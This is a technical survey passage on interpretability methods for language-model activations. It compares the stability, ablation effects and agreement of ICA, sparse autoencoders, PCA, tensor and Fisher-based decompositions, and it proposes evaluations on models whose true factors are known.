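Picozzi perturbed the subspace from which Pythia models read out their predictions, re-optimised the other parameters and measured the loss on new text. The loss rose in proportion to the squared chordal distance between the original and perturbed subspaces, sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k. Predictions can therefore identify a subspace of a given size, but not the coordinates inside it. Fisher-IRG and the Tucker decomposition have the same limit.

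### Stability across seeds and data

A method that returns different components on each run cannot be finding a unique set of true ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth. But agreement is not sufficient, because PCA returns the same components every time even when they mix two concepts, as in "cat plus car" and "cat minus car".

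FastICA, CP and NPEFF start from random values, so an analyst should run each from several starting points and check whether the results agree. ICA should also be rerun on new data. Eigenvectors of an average G involve no random start if they are computed exactly, so repeating the calculation on the same data gives the same result, and only a new sample of contexts can show whether they are stable.

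To measure the stability of individual features, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They then calculated how often each feature of one SAE had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones.

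Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence that the unstable features span a reproducible subspace has to be judged against the chance baseline. The effective rank of these features' directions was about 60% of the model's width, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would have an overlap of around 0.6. Better evidence comes from a classifier they trained to recognise unstable features from the features' writing vectors in one SAE. It worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, with an F1 score of about 0.7.

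### Scoring any direction with G

We can compare writing vectors from every method on one scale by computing vᵀGv for each vector v. The ranking does not depend on the coordinates if we scale each v so that one unit is one standard deviation of its component's score, instead of giving it a Euclidean length of one.

In the three-source example, each source has a pooled standard deviation of √2.5. A step of a tenth of a standard deviation has a predicted effect of 0 nats for source 1, 0.0056 for source 2 and 0.00056 for source 3. A real ICA component can therefore have a predicted effect of zero. For the same reason, Fisher information does not give a proper distance between all activations, so Mabrok has to assume that every direction in which the activations can vary changes the output.

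The calculation is simpler than finding eigenvectors because it needs no backpropagation. The finite-difference step from *FishBack* gives Jv. Multiplying Jv by W_U gives the change in each token's score, and vᵀGv is the variance of these changes under p. The average of vᵀGv over contexts can then be compared with the same average for random directions, which serve as a control.

Scoring directions by vᵀGv favors Fisher methods, just as kurtosis favors ICA, variance favors PCA and tensor reconstruction error favors CP. A high vᵀGv is informative for an ICA component because ICA finds it without using the model's output, whereas for an eigenvector of G it only confirms that the code works.

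### Ablation

Ablating a component means subtracting its contribution (its score times its writing vector) from every activation. If two components are the same, ablating either one should change the model in the same way.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports this test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with features of the other four. A pair passed if the squared difference between the effects of the two ablations was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or replaced the second SAE with one whose writing vectors stayed random.

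Li also derived a formula for the difference between two ablations at the layer where they take place:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the writing vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of scores, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those lists. With c = 0.7, the error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 even if both features have identical scores on every token (ρ = r = 1), which is well above the limit of 0.25. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.6 and r = 1, the error is 0.86 because the features are active on different tokens, even though their writing vectors point in nearly the same direction.

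The error at the layer predicted the outcome of the full test well. It was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, compared with 3.4% for a rule based on the cosines of the reading and writing vectors. Li added the rule based on this error only after seeing the main results, and neither rule has been tested this way on a language model. But the formula for the error applies to any pair of components that have scores and writing vectors, whichever methods they come from.

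For components that are not the same, an analyst usually wants to know which one changes a concept with fewer side effects. Ablating equal numbers of components is a poor comparison when the dictionaries differ in size, as they did in targeted probe perturbation. One can instead remove components in order of relevance until the average KL divergence reaches a fixed value, say 0.1 nats, and then compare how much of the change concerns the target concept. For small steps, G gives the right size directly. A step tv has a predicted divergence of κ nats when

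t = √(2κ / vᵀGv).

With κ = 0.01, this is 0.21 for source 2 and 0.67 for source 3. No step along source 1 is large enough.

### How far ICA and sparse autoencoders agree

Liu and Han compared each ICA component's writing vector with those of a public SAE in the same layer and recorded the highest cosine similarity. Most components overlapped moderately with their nearest SAE feature, and the median overlap changed little with depth. They also selected the components with the lowest, median and highest overlap from the 50 that annotators had labelled in each model. The table lists these cosines with the labels and kurtosis from the annotation study. The last column gives the nearest SAE feature's rank by strength on the token where the ICA component scores highest.

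| Model | Cosine | Label of the ICA component | Excess kurtosis | Rank of the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | Water, removed | 6.7 | Inactive |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.44 | After | 298 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | Conditional repetition | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | "71" in a number | 0.5 | Inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.43 | Accusation of bad behaviour | 4.3 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | Female-centred narrative | 10 | 3 |
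| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | Certain name | 1.0 | Inactive |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.42 | Study protocol | 46 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.68 | Either/or, whether/or | 5.0 | 3 |

The lowest cosine for GPT-2 Small is below the 0.15 that random directions would give, so that component has no counterpart by this measure. The components with the lowest cosines in the other two models are nearly Gaussian, and annotators had little confidence in their labels, so ICA may have found nothing there. A second expert, however, confirmed that the "water" component responds to the word "water". An SAE feature for the same word may exist with a different writing vector, and comparing scores could find it even though comparing cosines does not.

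A median cosine of about 0.43 is well above chance but still low, since at that cosine the nearest SAE direction accounts for less than a fifth of the component's squared length. By Li's formula, even an SAE feature with perfectly matching scores and the best possible scale would leave an error of 1 − 0.43² = 0.82. Ablating the component and ablating the SAE feature would therefore remove quite different things from the layer, even where both respond to the same word.

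Two more comparisons would make the overlap easier to interpret. The first is the overlap between two SAEs trained with different seeds, since SAEs do not fully agree with each other either. The second matches each ICA component with several SAE features at once. If an SAE has split one component among five features, none of the five will be close to it, but together they might reconstruct it. Li built replacements of this kind from up to eight features, adding at each step the feature that most reduced the error.

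ICA and the SAE also differ in how their scores change along a sentence. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, several ICA components kept responding through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the SAE features mostly responded to one token or a short span. The comparison covers only the strongest components in one sentence, and the SAE's threshold makes brief responses more likely.

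### Comparing human labels

Labels can be used to compare components from different spaces, such as an activation direction and a parameter direction. But matching labels are weak evidence, because a label describes only part of what a component does. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma SAE feature as positive affirmations and encouragement, while Liu and Han labelled its nearest ICA component (cosine 0.73) as female-centred narrative. In their tests, the SAE feature scored 99.5 on a sentence that begins "She's passionate about books", 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on one about a man who loves cars and football. The feature responds more strongly to the text about a woman, a similarity to the ICA component that the labels don't reflect.

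A fair comparison would include random directions, give annotators the same kind of evidence for every component, and not tell them which method it came from. Using the same kind of evidence is difficult because the natural evidence for an ICA component is a list of texts, while for an eigenvector of G it is a list of tokens whose probabilities rise or fall. Annotators could look at both lists for every component.

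### Models with known factors

None of these measures can show that a component is correct, because nobody knows the true features of a large language model. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial data with a known structure. The data come from five hidden processes that run in parallel, each emitting one symbol per step. Three processes have three possible symbols and two have four. The model receives only one number from 0 to 431 that encodes all five symbols, so nothing in its input indicates that there are five parts.

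To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of what the past implies about each process. It could represent all combinations jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or each process separately in its own plane, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The activations of a trained model of width 120 had 95% of their variance in 11 dimensions, whereas the joint representation would need 135. Models of width 480, which had enough dimensions for the joint representation, also learned the separate one.

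Shai and colleagues located the planes by holding four processes fixed and varying the fifth. They subtracted the mean activation for each fixed setting and applied PCA to what remained. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they were nearly orthogonal, but not exactly. The projection overlap between the leading planes of different processes fell sharply during training.

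The factored form also appeared when it was not the best solution. When some tokens in the data were replaced with random ones, the processes were no longer independent given the tokens, so representing them separately lost information. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, then slowly used more dimensions if the noise was high.

These models would be a good test for all three methods, and the theory predicts where each should succeed. The two coordinates within a plane depend on each other, so ICA's individual directions are less meaningful than the planes, and independent subspace analysis suits the data better. CP could use the covariance matrices from the five experiments that each vary one process. Both components of a process would have a non-zero gain only in that process's experiment, so CP could identify the planes but not the axes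 within them. For the Fisher method, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for the five symbols, so G is a sum of five matrices, one per plane. But three of the processes are identical, so if the model represents them at the same scale, their eigenvalues will coincide on average and the eigenvectors can mix the three processes.

The test's ten dimensions fit easily into 120, so the models can represent them without superposition. Success on this test therefore would not show that a method can handle thousands of overlapping features.

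A known task in a real model offers a compromise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model uses three attributes, namely the repeated name, the other name and their order. For each value of an attribute, such as "the other name is Mary", Makelov and colleagues calculated a reference direction by subtracting the overall mean activation from the mean activation with that value. They then tested whether a dictionary could do what the reference directions do:

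- *Sufficiency*: does the model still solve the task if the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation?
- *Necessity*: does it fail if one removes the reconstruction and leaves only the error?
- *Control*: can one change a single attribute by editing a few features?

A dictionary can pass these tests with directions quite different from the reference ones. Edits made with some SAEs trained on the task's sentences were about as effective as edits made with the reference directions. For ICA, only the control test would be informative. A full ICA basis is invertible, so it rebuilds every activation exactly and passes the other two tests automatically.

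### Subspaces and regions instead of directions

All of the matching measures assume that we know the right unit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) argues that the right unit is often a subspace with many dimensions. Many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "a". A model can pack such features closely into one subspace without much interference, and keep that subspace orthogonal to the subspaces for other variables, such as the topic.

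Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. Points in a block lie on a few lines and have close neighbours if the block holds a single group of mutually exclusive features, but they spread out if it combines parts of two groups. During training, the method merges any two blocks that share too much information. Its goal is close to that of independent subspace analysis, since smaller distances correspond roughly to less dependence between blocks.

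Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on five pieces of information that GPT-2 Small is known to use, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the content of one block at a time with its content from another text, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. The coefficient is 0 if all blocks matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. With the best settings they tried, the new method averaged 0.71 over three versions of this measure. Clusters of SAE features averaged 0.56, PCA 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21. The SAE clusters did better than the new method on two of the five tests when Huang and Hahn did not adjust for the size or variance of the blocks.

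The blocks are also large. The search started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 256-dimensional block carried facts the model had memorised, and a 64-dimensional block carried facts from the prompt. An analyst still has to find out what varies inside such a block. ICA could help with this, since it can look for non-Gaussian directions within one block.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, question a different assumption, that one set of directions applies to the whole activation space. They divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions and model an activation in region k as

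h = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the centre of the region, W_k has ten columns and z is a Gaussian vector. Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, and others a single word such as "National" in various contexts. Related regions often lie next to each other. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

Because z is Gaussian, the rotation problem also arises within each region, so the ten columns of W_k have no individual meaning. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the local subspace as a whole, along with the centre. One can compare the local subspace with the outputs of other methods by projection overlap. The centre is a point, but subtracting the overall mean turns it into a direction.

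RAVEL is a benchmark which tests whether a method can find and replace the part of an activation that holds a fact about a place. With supervised selection of the relevant components, the region model changed the continent correctly in 85.7% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 71.7% for SAEs and 70.0% for PCA. Using only the centres of the regions worked equally well. But on a test about the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39%, so the information about position lies in the variation within regions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the region model scored 70.5% on the multiple-choice test, below the 74.3% for PCA.

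Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts make up 96% of their reconstructions and 29% of SAE reconstructions, but the criteria for interpretability differed. For the variation within a region, annotators judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant activations lacked. For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether an existing description fitted the context, so a feature could be judged uninterpretable because its description was poor.

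### A comparison on one model

A brief arXiv search found no study that runs ICA, a tensor decomposition and a Fisher method on the same model. *ICA Lens* comes closest in scope, but it compares ICA only with SAEs, PCA and another form of dictionary learning. The networks of Shai and colleagues would be an easy place to start because they have only four layers, their code is public, and every method can be scored by the projection overlap between its output and the five known planes. GPT-2 Small would be the natural next step because J and G are small enough to compute in full, public SAEs exist, and the sentences about Mary and John give reference directions for a task the model is known to perform.
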